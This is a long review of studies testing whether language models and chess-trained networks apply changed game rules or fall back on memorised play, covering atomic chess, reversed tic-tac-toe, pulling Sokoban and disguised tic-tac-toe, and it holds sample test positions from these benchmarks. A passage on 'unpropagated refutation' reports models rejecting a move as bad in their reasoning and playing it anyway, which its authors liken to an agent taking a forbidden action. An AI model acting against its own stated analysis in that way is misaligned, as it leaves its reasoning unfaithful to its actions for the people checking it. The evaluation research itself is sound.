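The comparison between opening and random-move positions largely avoids this objection, because random-move positions have few checks and almost full material, about 38 points a side. Claude's illegal-move rate still rose from 2.2% in opening positions to 17.0% in random-move positions, Gemini's from 0.2% to 8.2%, and GPT-5's at minimal effort from 3.0% to 21.0%. The study's best-supported result is therefore that models answering with little or no reasoning follow the rules much more reliably on familiar boards. This result does not extend to GPT-5 at moderate effort, which made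 no illegal moves in either group.

GPT-5's average loss at moderate effort rose from 9 to 70 centipawns. This increase is harder to interpret because random play leaves pieces undefended, so each move can win or lose more. In one random-move position, White can capture a knight and is more than three pawns ahead. GPT-3.5 pushed a pawn instead and lost a piece.

The results may also depend on how the position is split into tokens. The FEN of a common opening may break into a few familiar tokens, while that of an odd position may break into many unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues tested two notations for the answers but only one for the positions. They argue that a model thrown off by unfamiliar tokens would still be relying too much on familiar patterns. That may be true, but it would be a different fault from being unable to work out a move. They also acknowledge that they could not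 vary familiarity separately from the structure of the position, and suggest testing rare positions that match common ones in material and number of legal moves.

The experiment reveals little about goals. The aim was checkmate in all three groups, and no position turned a previously best move into a mistake. An illegal move shows that the model misread the board or misapplied a rule, whatever its goal was.

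### A network trained only on chess

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár obtained better results on legality with a very different model, a chess-playing network that has 270 million parameters and does not process ordinary language. They trained it on about 525 million positions from Lichess games, each written in FEN and paired with Stockfish's choice of move. The network picks from 1,968 possible moves and can pick an illegal one.

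Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise when pawns promote, and the researchers later used them as tests. Other tests used shuffled starting line-ups, some allowed in Chess960 and some not. The most extreme boards had the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

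| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches engine's first choice | In engine's top three | In engine's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
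| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

The network nearly always moved legally, including on kinds of board it had never trained on. On the unusual puzzles, it made four illegal moves in 1,000 positions, each time moving a pinned piece, one that can't move away without exposing its own king to capture. There were 342 positions with a pin, so it usually handled pins correctly. Many of the general models' illegal moves also involved lines of attack on their own king, the part of the rules that covers both pins and checks.

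### Why agreement with the engine is low

The network's agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell much further than its rate of legal moves, from 56% on ordinary game positions to 23% on shuffled starts. This doesn't show that the network played badly, because several moves are about equally good at the start of a game and two strong players can easily choose differently. In a Lichess puzzle, any move but the solution makes the player's position considerably worse, so disagreement usually means a mistake.

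The puzzles are therefore the fairest comparison, and on them the network did almost as well with unusual boards as with ordinary ones. It found the first move in 67.7% of the unusual puzzles and 70.5% of the ordinary ones, and the whole solution in 54.7% and 58.8% respectively. The unusual boards are only mildly unusual, though, because apart from an extra queen they look like ordinary late-game positions.

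Accepting any of the engine's top ten moves makes the test too lenient. The network scored 88.8% on Chess960 starts, but a player choosing at random from 20 legal moves would score 50%. Mészáros and colleagues note that neither Stockfish nor the network usually opens by pushing a pawn only one square, which leaves 12 realistic first moves. A random choice among those 12 would be in the top ten roughly 80% of the time.

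Comparing the network's moves with Stockfish's first choice is more revealing here. A player who always pushed the d-pawn two squares would have matched that choice in 150 of the 959 starting positions (15.6%). The network matched it in 22.7%, so it seems to take some account of the pieces behind the pawns, but not much.

Play on the extra-piece boards is harder to judge. A side with three queens often has many winning moves, and checking only for the engine's top choice counts a slower win and a blunder alike as misses. Centipawn loss or Win% loss would help separate them. For the wider lists of engine moves, Mészáros and colleagues left out boards with too few legal moves, so only 543 of the 1,000 extra-piece boards remain in the top-ten column.

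On the boards crowded with knights and rooks, the network agreed with the engine about as often as random choice would, assuming White has about 70 legal moves on a typical board. Many of those moves presumably win, so the rate of agreement understates how well the network played. But the network moved illegally about one time in ten, and Mészáros and colleagues count its play on these boards as a failure to adapt.

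### Full games of Chess960 and Horde

The network also played 500 games in each of three versions of chess, 100 against each of five weakened settings of Stockfish. In ordinary chess it scored 61%, counting draws as half, and came third of the six players. In Chess960 it scored 36% and came fifth. Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way from any starting position, so the drop suggests that some of the network's strength came from patterns typical of ordinary games. In Chess960, Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for both sides, so the network did not have to find its own opening moves.

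The network's results in the two versions were closer on Lichess. In very fast games, it reached a rating of 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960, better than 48.5% and 42.9% of players respectively. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish does not. That is plausible, but the opponents were not comparable. Humans were the opponents in 14% of the ordinary games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and the average opponent's rating was 1572 in ordinary chess and 2041 in Chess960.

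The network did worst in Horde, the variant with the army of white pawns. It came last with a score of 15%, although 94.7% of its moves as White and 97.2% as Black were legal. Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 76 of its 250 games as Black, but their results table shows 45 wins as Black and 31 as White, a total of 76, which fits the score of 15%.

The corrected number further weakens the evidence that the network adapted to Black's goal. Black also won 61% of the games between engines, so the network's better results as Black (18%, against 12% as White) may arise because the game favors Black. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the version for the 2026 ICML conference, describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

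### Looking for chess ideas inside the network

A network might play an unfamiliar position badly because it no longer recognises the features that matter. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this on a similar 270-million-parameter network. They chose six ideas that human players use, such as the knight outpost (a square deep in enemy territory where pawns can't attack the knight) and control of the centre. They collected 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each idea, labelled by players rated above 2200.

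To see whether the network represents these ideas, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict from the network's internal activity whether a position shows the idea. Guessing would score around 50%. The most accurate kind of probe, trained on ordinary positions, recognised knight outposts with 83.6% accuracy in ordinary chess and 72.4% in Chess960. The figures for control of the centre were 77.2% and 72.9%.

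Lomasov and colleagues describe the general drop as 10 to 20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their results, accuracy fell for every idea and every kind of probe, but by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Probes trained and tested only on Chess960 positions did no better overall, with 72.5% for outposts. The Chess960 positions may therefore be harder to classify, or 240 of them may be too few to train on, so the drop alone doesn't show that the network had memorised anything. In the network's deeper layers, closer to its choice of move, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% even for ordinary chess, so it is unclear whether the network uses these ideas to choose its moves.

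### How training positions and prompts affect legality

The range of positions in a model's training data can greatly affect whether it plays legally. The KinGPT variant that Tang trained on positions from Stockfish games rarely solved the forced-checkmate puzzles, and only 28.3% of its moves on them were legal. For the two variants trained on 13 million puzzles, 98.5% and 99.5% of moves were legal.

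The weak variant trained on only about 55,000 positions. Its training ran to 25 billion characters, so it went through each position thousands of times, whereas the network of Mészáros and colleagues went through its 525 million positions fewer than five times. Heavy repetition of a small set encourages a model to memorise, so the weak variant is an extreme case of what a test with unfamiliar positions is meant to detect.

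Tang also found that the wording of a request can change how often a model plays legal moves. Telling the models how many moves they needed to force checkmate raised the legal-move rate of OpenLLaMA 3B from 5.5% to 20.0% but lowered that of RedPajama 3B from 19.3% to 3.1%, although the two models are the same size and were trained on the same text. The original study of ChessGPT reported that such a hint raised the model's accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%. On his own puzzles, Tang measured a change from 27.9% to 30.5%, within the margin of error. If a tester words the default and altered versions differently, the wording alone could therefore produce a gap in results.

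Allowing retries can make a model look more able than it is. Tang used a program that rejected bad moves and prompted the model again, up to ten times per position. This raised RedPajama's legal-move rate to 95.3% and its accuracy from 1.2% to 21.2%. But after an illegal move the program listed the legal ones, and a player choosing at random from 30 legal moves would find a single correct move within ten tries about a third of the time.

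### Why narrow and general models may differ

The difference may be due partly to practice, so it does not necessarily mean that training on chess alone teaches a model the rules and general training does not. The network of Mészáros and colleagues had done the test task, a position in FEN followed by a move, about 2.5 billion times. Chess is a small part of a general model's training text, and much of it is game records. A general model also has to convert a line of FEN into a board before it can consider any moves.

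The boards also differed, because shuffled starting line-ups keep the pawns in place with neither side in check, whereas more than half of the scattered positions begin with a check. The boards with many knights and rooks are the nearest equivalent to the scattered positions. Black has only a king on them, so White can't be in check or have a pinned piece. The network moved legally on 90.2% of these boards, while GPT-5 at moderate effort moved legally on about 99% of the scattered positions without a check. The comparison is rough because the boards differ, but it gives no sign that the specialised network has learned the rules better than a general model with time to reason.

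The chess-trained network answers in a single step, so its closest counterparts are general models at their lowest effort. It was far more reliable than they were. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same boards. Pleiss and colleagues suggest trying a chess-trained network on their scattered positions, and both groups have released their data and code.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is the newest general model in these experiments. Other recent chess tests don't show how newer models handle altered starting positions. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* tests Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it changes a rule instead of the position. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, re-ran current models for a new version of its *Chess Puzzles* benchmark in October 2026, but the puzzles have no altered starting positions.

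GPT-5 did better at moderate effort than at minimal effort, which suggests that minimal-effort results poorly predict how current models would handle unfamiliar positions when they have time to reason.

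## Changing the rules so that the familiar best move loses

The tests with unfamiliar chess positions kept the rules and aim of the game, but a rule change can turn the default game's best move into a serious mistake. A position where this happens is a *conflict position*, and the *old-rule move rate* is the share of conflict positions in which the model still plays the old best move.

### A conflict position in tic-tac-toe

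In one version of tic-tac-toe, three in a row loses. In an example position, with the cells numbered 1 to 9 by rows, X holds cells 1 and 2, O holds 4 and 5, and it is X's turn.

```
X X 3
O O 6
7 8 9
```

X has five possible moves. With best play from then on, they lead to these results:

| X plays | Usual rule | Three in a row loses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | X wins at once | X loses at once |
| 6 | Draw | X loses |
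| 7, 8 or 9 | X loses, because O plays 6 | Draw |

Cell 3 completes X's row, so it is the best move under the standard rule and the worst under the reversed rule.

Cell 6 is a subtler mistake. In the usual game it blocks O's row, but in the reversed game O would lose by playing there, so X has removed a danger to O. O can then take two of cells 7, 8 and 9 without completing a line, while X takes the other. That leaves X with cell 3, as in the sequence O 7, X 8, O 9, X 3.

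The other three moves draw, though some leave O fewer safe replies than others. If X plays 7, O can safely reply with 3, 8 or 9. If O chooses 8, X must take 9, because taking 6 would let O take 9 and leave X with only cell 3. O then takes 3 and X takes 6. If X plays 8 instead, O's only safe reply is 9, after which X takes 7, O takes 3 and X takes 6. If O replies with 3 or 7, X takes 9, and either remaining cell completes a line for O. If X starts with 9, the same holds with 8 and 9 exchanged.

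A player who knows the usual game has two habits here, completing their own row and otherwise blocking their opponent's. A model that has dropped the first habit but kept the second will play 6. The old-rule move rate counts only moves to 3, so a tester should count moves to 6 separately. The second error is also harder to avoid, because applying the new rule is enough to see that 3 loses, while seeing that 6 loses requires calculating four moves further.

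### Reading the old-rule move rate

A random player picks cell 3 in this position one time in five, which gives a baseline of 20%. Over 30 positions with five free cells each, that player would pick the old winning move about 6 times, and any count from 2 to 10 would be ordinary luck. A model that applies the new rule should pick that move close to 0% of the time. A rate near 20% is weak evidence for anything, since the model may be choosing more or less at random.

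The tester also needs the model's score on the same positions under the usual rule. Suppose a model takes the winning cell in 60% of them. If its old-rule move rate is 55% after the rule is reversed, it has hardly adapted. A model that goes from 98% to 55% has adapted in a fair number of positions.

In the example, 3 is also the lowest-numbered free cell, so a model that just picks the first free cell would look as if it were following the old rule. Turning the board by 180 degrees puts X on 9 and 8 and O on 6 and 5, and the old winning cell becomes 7, the highest-numbered free cell. A tester can use all eight rotations and reflections of the board to cancel out preferences for particular numbers.

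A position is useful only if the player has a choice. When cell 3 is the last one free, X has to play it under either rule, so the move is uninformative. The empty board is also a poor test, because the centre is a sound opening under both rules. *Move first, and become unbeatable* (2022), a strategy study of tic-tac-toe variants, notes that a draw is possible in both the usual and the reversed game, so a model may draw a whole game without facing a position where the two rules favour different moves. The study also covers a version in which both players write X and whoever completes any row loses. The first player can always force a win in that version, which makes the result of a game more informative.

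### A reversed goal leaves many moves unchanged

Doing the opposite of the usual thing works in the tic-tac-toe position above, but it fails as a general strategy for reversed games. Mathematicians call a game "misère" if making the last move loses. *An Investigation of Partizan Misere Games* (2010) stresses that misère play does not just swap the outcomes of normal play, and that most intuitions from normal play fail. It gives this as the reason why nearly all research has dealt with normal play.

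Changing Nim so that taking the last stone loses instead of wins rarely changes the best move. It does so only when exactly one pile has more than one stone. With piles of 1, 1 and 2, the player to move wins the normal game by taking the whole pile of 2. The opponent then takes a stone, and the player takes the last one. In the altered game, the same move loses because it leaves the player with the last stone. The player should instead take one stone from the pile of 2, which leaves three single stones and forces the opponent to take the last.

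A tester who scored every move of a Nim game would see mostly moves that are right whether the goal is to take the last object or to avoid taking it. Both versions are also common, so a model may have memorised the two methods and only need to pick the right one.

Larger games may offer more conflicts. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan played chess programs against one another in seven variants of chess. Each program weighed a different combination of strategic features, and they measured how much each feature contributed to winning with an index that economists use for voting power. Of the 11 features, 6 helped in some variants and hurt in others. The most valuable feature also differed in 5 of the 7 variants. These programs were not language models, so the result is not evidence about recall, but it suggests that rule changes in chess can make normally good strategy harmful, as these tests require.

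### Sokoban with pulling

In ordinary Sokoban, the player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a map unsolvable. *PACE* (2026) attributes much of the game's need for planning to this, in contrast with sliding puzzles, where a player can reverse any mistake.

The corridor `#-.@$#` has walls above and below it. From left to right, the symbols stand for a wall, an empty floor square, the goal, the player, a box and another wall. The player can't push the box because there is a wall behind it, so the map has no solution in the ordinary game.

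If the rules change so that the player can drag a box by stepping away from it, one step left puts the player on the goal square and the box where the player stood. A second step left brings the box onto the goal and solves the map. A model that relies on recall is likely to answer that the map is impossible or try to push the box right.

This corridor is stuck under the ordinary rules but can be solved under the changed ones. It is not strictly a conflict position, because the ordinary game has no best move to repeat. It works better as a question about whether the map has a solution than as a test of moves, because a player moving at random has a good chance of solving it. The first step can only be to the left, and the second is either left, which solves the map, or right.

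How the tester words the pulling rule matters a lot. If the player *may* pull but need not, every solution from the ordinary game still works, because the new rule only adds options. The player can also undo any push by stepping back and pulling the box, so no push makes the puzzle unsolvable. The altered game may well be more forgiving than the original.

If stepping away from a box *always* drags it, old solutions can fail. Here is a map with an empty row above the boxes:

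```
########
#------#
#.$@-$.#
########
```

In the ordinary game, the player steps left to push the first box onto its goal, then steps right three times to push the second box onto the other goal. Under automatic pulling, the first step right drags the first box off its goal, and after all three steps the box is three squares away from it. The player has to let go of the box by moving vertically, and the sequence left, up, right, right, down, right solves the map.

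The second step of the old solution is therefore a mistake under the new rule. A model that can correct its moves as it plays could recover by pushing the box straight back, but one that must submit its whole plan at once fails if it gives the old solution, so the two formats will give different results for the same mistake.

Anyone who reuses an existing prompt should also check it line by line for statements that contradict the new rules. The Sokoban instructions in *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a set of games for testing language models, include the words "you cannot pull a box", so adding a pulling rule to them would give the model contradictory instructions. Pulling variants also already exist. *Motion planning with pull moves* (2010) mentions Pukoban, a game with both pushing and pulling, and studies versions in which the player only pulls.

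### Atomic chess

The main experiment with conflict positions uses atomic chess. Ryan Co and Karthik Konuganti wrote four papers about it for workshops at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, including *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*. All four papers report the same main result for the same models, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Every capture in atomic chess causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece, and any non-pawn pieces on the eight surrounding squares. A player whose king blows up loses. Players can't make a capture that would blow up their own king, so a king can never capture anything.

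As a result, many moves that are good in ordinary chess become terrible. Taking an undefended knight with a queen normally wins the knight for nothing. In atomic chess the capture also removes the queen, so the player has traded a queen for a knight unless the explosion removes something else valuable.

Quiet moves can fail just as badly. Suppose a white knight on g5 attacks the pawn on f7 and Black's king is still on e8. In ordinary chess, White usually loses the knight by taking that pawn, because the king can take back. In atomic chess, the capture wins the game because it also destroys the king on the adjacent square. Black has to deal with the threat at once, so a normal developing move loses.

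Atomic chess is convenient for a test because it uses the same notation as standard chess. The move "Nxf7" and the FEN of a position are written the same way in both games, so the tester can keep the position and change only the description of the rules given to the model.

#### How the researchers chose the positions

In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti took 200 positions from Lichess, 100 from ordinary games and 100 from atomic games. They kept only positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder under atomic rules. They call this property "variant divergence" and treat it as adjustable, since a stricter threshold leaves positions where the two games diverge more sharply.

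It makes sense to take positions from both ordinary and atomic games. Positions from ordinary games look like the ones most common in a model's training data, so they should trigger recall most strongly. Positions from atomic games often have gaps where explosions cleared the board, and they are the ones an atomic player has to deal with. *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, by Co and Konuganti, describes the trap positions slightly differently, as coming from atomic games, and does not mention the half from ordinary games.

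For each position, Co and Konuganti compared the model's Win% loss under ordinary rules with its loss under atomic rules. They measured the loss from single moves, which suits a test built from selected positions. *LLM CHESS* (2025) uses the same Lichess scale but averages the chance of winning over a whole game to see whether a model usually held the better position.

#### What the models did

The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026 and since superseded. Their average Win% loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as high under atomic rules as under ordinary rules on the same positions. Co and Konuganti estimated uncertainty ranges by repeatedly drawing positions at random from their set and recalculating the result each time.

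Three further comparisons help with the interpretation:

- More reasoning effort reduced the loss under atomic rules but did not remove the gap.
- Taking the statement of the atomic rules out of the prompt made performance collapse.
- On positions that the researchers had not filtered for conflict, the effect was hidden.

*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* argues from this evidence that the models show "policy-level memorization", meaning that they have memorised a way of choosing moves, which a model can do without being able to recite any particular game. Researchers often look for memorisation by getting a model to reproduce training text word for word, which would miss this kind.

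### How much the atomic result proves

A ratio of 4.6 could come from losses of 2 and 9.2 percentage points, a modest weakness, or from losses of 10 and 46 points, a severe one. As with GPT-5's ratio of losses on scattered and opening positions, a small loss in the familiar case can make the ratio large even if the atomic play is decent.

The selection of positions also raises the ratio. In all 200 positions, the ordinary best move loses nothing under ordinary rules and a great deal under atomic rules. If a model recalls that move in one position out of five and loses 40 points each time, those positions alone add 8 points to its average atomic loss and nothing to its ordinary loss. The ratio therefore measures how models play where recalling the ordinary best move does the most harm, not how much worse they are at atomic chess in general.

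That is a reasonable thing to measure, as long as readers remember that the positions were selected. If habit and the new rule disagree in 5% of all positions, the same model would lose an extra 0.4 points on average over unfiltered positions, and its other mistakes can hide a loss that small almost completely. The published gap is therefore no evidence that these models play most atomic positions very badly.

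The more serious objection is that atomic chess may be harder to calculate. One capture can clear up to nine squares, a piece's neighbours matter as much as its defenders, and a game can end from a position that looks calm. Even a player with no habits from ordinary chess might find such positions harder than ordinary ones. Co and Konuganti compare the same positions under two sets of rules, which controls for the position but not for the amount of calculation required.

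A comparison within atomic chess would address this better. The tester could choose positions where the ordinary best move is also good under atomic rules, match them to the conflict positions by number of pieces and legal moves, and compare the model's atomic loss in the two groups. Both groups require calculating explosions, so if the model did much worse in the conflict positions, difficulty would be a poor explanation.

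The model's choice of wrong moves also matters. A chess position often has about 30 legal moves, so a random player would choose the best move under ordinary rules about 3% of the time. A model that chose it in 40% of the conflict positions would be showing a habit, while one that spread its blunders over many different moves would look more like a player who can't work out the effects of explosions. Average Win% loss combines both kinds of error, but the old-rule move rate separates them.

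The effect of reasoning effort fits either explanation. If the models start from a familiar move and sometimes reject it after further reasoning, more reasoning gives them more chances to reject it. If atomic chess is just hard, more reasoning helps as it does with most hard problems.

The result without the rule statement is more informative. It shows that the models used the rule when they had it, since a model relying purely on recall would have played ordinary chess in both conditions. What else it shows depends on whether the shortened prompt still identifies the variant. If the prompt gives no hint of it, playing ordinary chess is a sensible response to a position that looks like ordinary chess. If the prompt still names atomic chess, the collapse would mean that the models could not retrieve the rules from the name alone, or did not use them.

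So the models fall between the two extremes. They do better with the rule than without it, but they still give away far more under it than in ordinary chess. Co and Konuganti similarly conclude that the models can partly use an explicit new rule, but often fail to account for its effects on the board and on how the game ends when they make their final choice of move.

### Unpropagated refutation

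Co and Konuganti also read the models' written reasoning and found a recurring pattern they call *unpropagated refutation*, in which the model considers a move, correctly works out that it is bad under atomic rules, and then plays it anyway. In tic-tac-toe, the model would write that cell 3 completes a row and loses, and then answer "3". They report that this was the main way the models failed to combine the steps of a decision.

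Where this pattern occurs, it rules out the explanations that the model missed the rule, misidentified the game or failed to work out the relevant explosion. The mistake arises between the analysis and the answer.

A model could return to the familiar move after rejecting it for several reasons. It may be so strongly inclined towards that move that it plays it when it has to choose. Or it may look at several other moves, wrongly decide that they are worse, and go back to the first, which would show poor judgement about the alternatives and have little to do with recall. In a long text, it might also lose track of which moves it had rejected. A tester could separate some of these explanations by checking whether the trace contains a reason for going back.

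Examples from reasoning traces show that the pattern exists, but any estimate of how often it occurs depends on how strictly the reader defines a rejection. A remark such as "this looks risky" is much weaker than working out that the king blows up. Model developers may also show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, which can omit the sentence in which the model changed its mind.

The written reasoning may not have caused the choice anyway. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes a test of this in a four-in-a-row game on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns. The researchers split a trace into numbered paragraphs and label each with the candidate move it belongs to. They then cut the paragraphs about one candidate and have the model continue from the edited text as the start of its own answer. If the model now chooses a different move, the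 removed paragraphs influenced its choice.

The same kind of edit could work in atomic chess, where a tester would delete the passage in which the model rejects the familiar move. If the model plays that move just as often without the rejection, the rejection had no effect on the choice. If it plays the move more often, the rejection was making the move less likely but not always preventing it. A tester could also delete the paragraph that first proposes the move. If the model still plays it, its preference for the move doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

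In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti present the pattern as a safety problem for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the task) contained the rule word for word, and the models submitted their moves through a tool call, a structured request that another program carries out. Co and Konuganti compare the pattern with an agent that recognises an action as forbidden and takes it anyway.

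A blunder in atomic chess is only loosely comparable to ignoring a prohibition. The blunder is a legal move that loses, so the model fails to pursue its stated aim without breaking a rule. An agent might ignore a prohibition for quite different reasons. Illegal captures, such as those that blow up the player's own king, would be a closer parallel, and a tester could count them separately. Drawing conclusions about a model's goals from such errors requires further evidence about its abilities.

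### Tests with a reversed goal

Atomic chess changes what captures do and adds a way to win, but both players still want to destroy the enemy king. The cleanest test of goal-directed play would keep the moves and reverse the goal. As of October 2026, no published test seems to have had language models play antichess (where players try to lose all their pieces), play tic-tac-toe where three in a row loses, or try to lose an ordinary game. Horde gave Black an unfamiliar goal, but there was no way to explain that goal to the chess-only network that played it.

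The closest test has models judge finished games. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi and Dots and Boxes. Each game had 300 finished boards, with no draws and equal numbers of wins for each player. A model saw a board and a rule and had to name the winner or the loser. Under the standard rule, a player wins by, for example, getting three in a row or having more pieces. Under the inverse rule, that player loses. The boards were the same under both rules, and the prompts never named the games.

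When the models answered directly, they were right 67.1% of the time under the standard rule and 52.5% under the inverse rule. Guessing gives 50%. Thirteen of the fourteen models did worse under the inverse rule, including GPT-5.2, which went from 88.0% to 76.4%. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because its score on Connect Four rose from 53.0% to 86.7%, a rise that recall of the standard rule can't explain.

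As a rough estimate, if the models had read the boards equally well in both conditions but always applied the standard rule, they would have scored 32.9% under the inverse rule, because every right answer would have become wrong and every wrong answer right. If they had always applied the inverse rule, they would have scored 67.1%. Their actual score of 52.5% is a little over halfway between the two. One small model, Molmo2-4B, scored 63.3% under the standard rule and 34.1% under the inverse rule, about what a model that ignored the change would score.

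Letting the models reason in writing raised the scores to 85.0% and 74.1%, though a gap between them remained. By the same calculation, a model that ignored the inverse rule would now score only 15%, so the models applied the rule most of the time.

In one version of the prompt, Alam replaced the words "winner" and "loser" with the invented tags KAP and POM, so that a player with fewer pieces "is KAP" and the question was who is KAP. For direct answers, the gap between the two rules shrank from 14.6 points to 2.3. When the prompt added that KAP means a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one, the gap rose again to 12.7. The models could evidently read the boards and apply a reversed condition, but they had trouble when the condition conflicted with what winning usually means.

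This makes it harder to turn the design into a test of play. A player needs to know which outcome to aim for, so the tester has to tell the model to try to become KAP, and that instruction may bring the old associations back.

When Alam trained models further on one rule, they got better at that rule and worse at the opposite one. Training on both rules improved performance more broadly. Such a habit seems to depend on which rule a model has practised, and the usual rule dominates ordinary text.

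Naming the winner of a finished board is much less than playing, since the model doesn't have to choose a move or look ahead. But it is a good preliminary check, like Wu and colleagues' questions about where the pieces start. Before asking for a move in the worked tic-tac-toe position, a tester can ask who has won if X holds 1, 2 and 3. A model that answers wrongly hasn't taken in the new goal. If it answers correctly and then plays 3, it has taken in the goal but made a mistake in choosing the move.

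Losing on purpose at ordinary chess would be fairly easy to score if the opponent still plays to win. Both sides then want the same result, so the moves Stockfish rates worst for the model are roughly the ones that serve its aim. If both sides try to lose, the tester needs an engine for the reversed game. In either case, weak players often lose without trying to, so a loss alone is little evidence that the model meant to lose. The model would also have to worsen its position more per move than a player who picks moves at random, and more than it does when told to win.

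## Changing the board or its description: tic-tac-toe and Sokoban

In reversed tic-tac-toe and pulling Sokoban, a move that is good in the original game can become a mistake. Researchers can also keep the rules and change only the words, the symbols or the map.

### Tic-tac-toe played with numbers

Two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and each number can be claimed only once. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe in disguise, because the numbers fit into a 3×3 square:

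```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

Every row, column and diagonal of the square adds up to 15. Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and tic-tac-toe has eight winning lines. So every winning set of numbers is a line in the square, and claiming a number is the same as marking its cell.

Suppose the first player takes 5 and the second takes 7. The first player takes 2 and threatens 8 (2 + 5 + 8), so the second player has to take 8. The first player then takes 4 and threatens both 6 (4 + 5 + 6) and 9 (2 + 4 + 9), and the second player can block only one. In the square, the first player holds the centre and two corners, a standard trap in tic-tac-toe.

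The usual advice to answer a centre opening in a corner also carries over. The centre of the square is 5 and the corners are the even numbers, so if the opponent opens with 5, any even number holds the draw and any odd number loses against best play. A player who has recognised the game can apply this advice, while a player who hasn't must find the right reply by adding.

### Four disguises and nine models

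In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, from August 2026, Jakub Rada and Viliam Lisý compared ordinary tic-tac-toe with four disguised versions:

- In the *hidden* version, the marks are B and W instead of X and O, and the prompt doesn't name the game.
- The *number* version is the game described above.
- The *plus-5* version uses the numbers 6 to 14, and three numbers win if they add up to 30.
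- In the *river* version, players claim jump lengths from 1 to 9 and win with three lengths that exactly cross a river 15 units wide.

Each of nine models played 100 games of every version against a program that plays perfectly, and switched sides halfway. Most of the models ran at high reasoning effort. Rada and Lisý counted a move as optimal if the perfect program could have chosen it, and left out positions in which every legal move is equally good. They also searched summaries of the models' reasoning for the name of the original game.

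The table gives the percentage of optimal moves. The figure in brackets is the percentage of reasoning traces that named tic-tac-toe.

| Model (tested 2026) | Ordinary | Hidden | Number | Plus-5 | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 (83) | 88.8 (93) | 78.5 (42) | 84.4 (48) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 (100) | 99.1 (92) | 99.1 (26) | 70.3 (19) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 (94) | 90.1 (95) | 77.9 (54) | 83.5 (74) |
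| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 (36) | 96.7 (59) | 97.1 (58) | 95.3 (86) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 99.5 (41) | 100 (76) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 (100) | 100 (100) | 98.6 (63) | 72.1 (44) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 (49) | 100 (58) | 99.5 (44) | 99.1 (71) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (98) | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 100 (98) |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 (42) | 100 (91) | 93.7 (28) | 95.9 (76) |

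Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguises left play largely unchanged, but this is true of only five of the nine models, which never fell more than about two points below their ordinary score. The other four lost about ten points or more on at least one disguise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made about 4 mistakes per 100 moves on the ordinary board and about 30 in the river version, and Qwen 3.5 did nearly as badly.

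The river story may be part of the reason. A player can end up with four or five lengths and may use any three of them to win, but the story describes crossing in three jumps. A model that took this to mean its first three jumps would misjudge many positions. Those errors would come from the disguise making the rules less clear and would have nothing to do with recall.

All nine models did at least as well in the number version as on the ordinary board. Rada and Lisý think this is because the square is a magic square, a famous puzzle that the models have probably read about. This weakens the experiment, which assumes that the disguises are unlikely to appear in training text. Adding three numbers may also be easier for a language model than spotting a diagonal in lines of text.

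A model can also score the same on two versions of a game but write more on one of them. Every model wrote more per move in the river version than in the ordinary one, from about 1.5 times as much for GPT-OSS to 4.4 times for GPT-5.4. Writing more helps on the ordinary board, where GPT-5 mini made 75.8% optimal moves at low effort, with 351 tokens per move, and 92.2% at high effort, with 1,899. The disguises might therefore have lowered scores more if the models' reasoning had been tightly limited.

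### When the model recognises the game

Once a model notices that the number game is tic-tac-toe, it can arrange the numbers in the square, recall the usual move and translate it back. A model that had memorised all of tic-tac-toe would play the disguised game perfectly without working anything out. Reversing the goal avoids this problem, because the recalled move is wrong even if the model knows which game it is playing.

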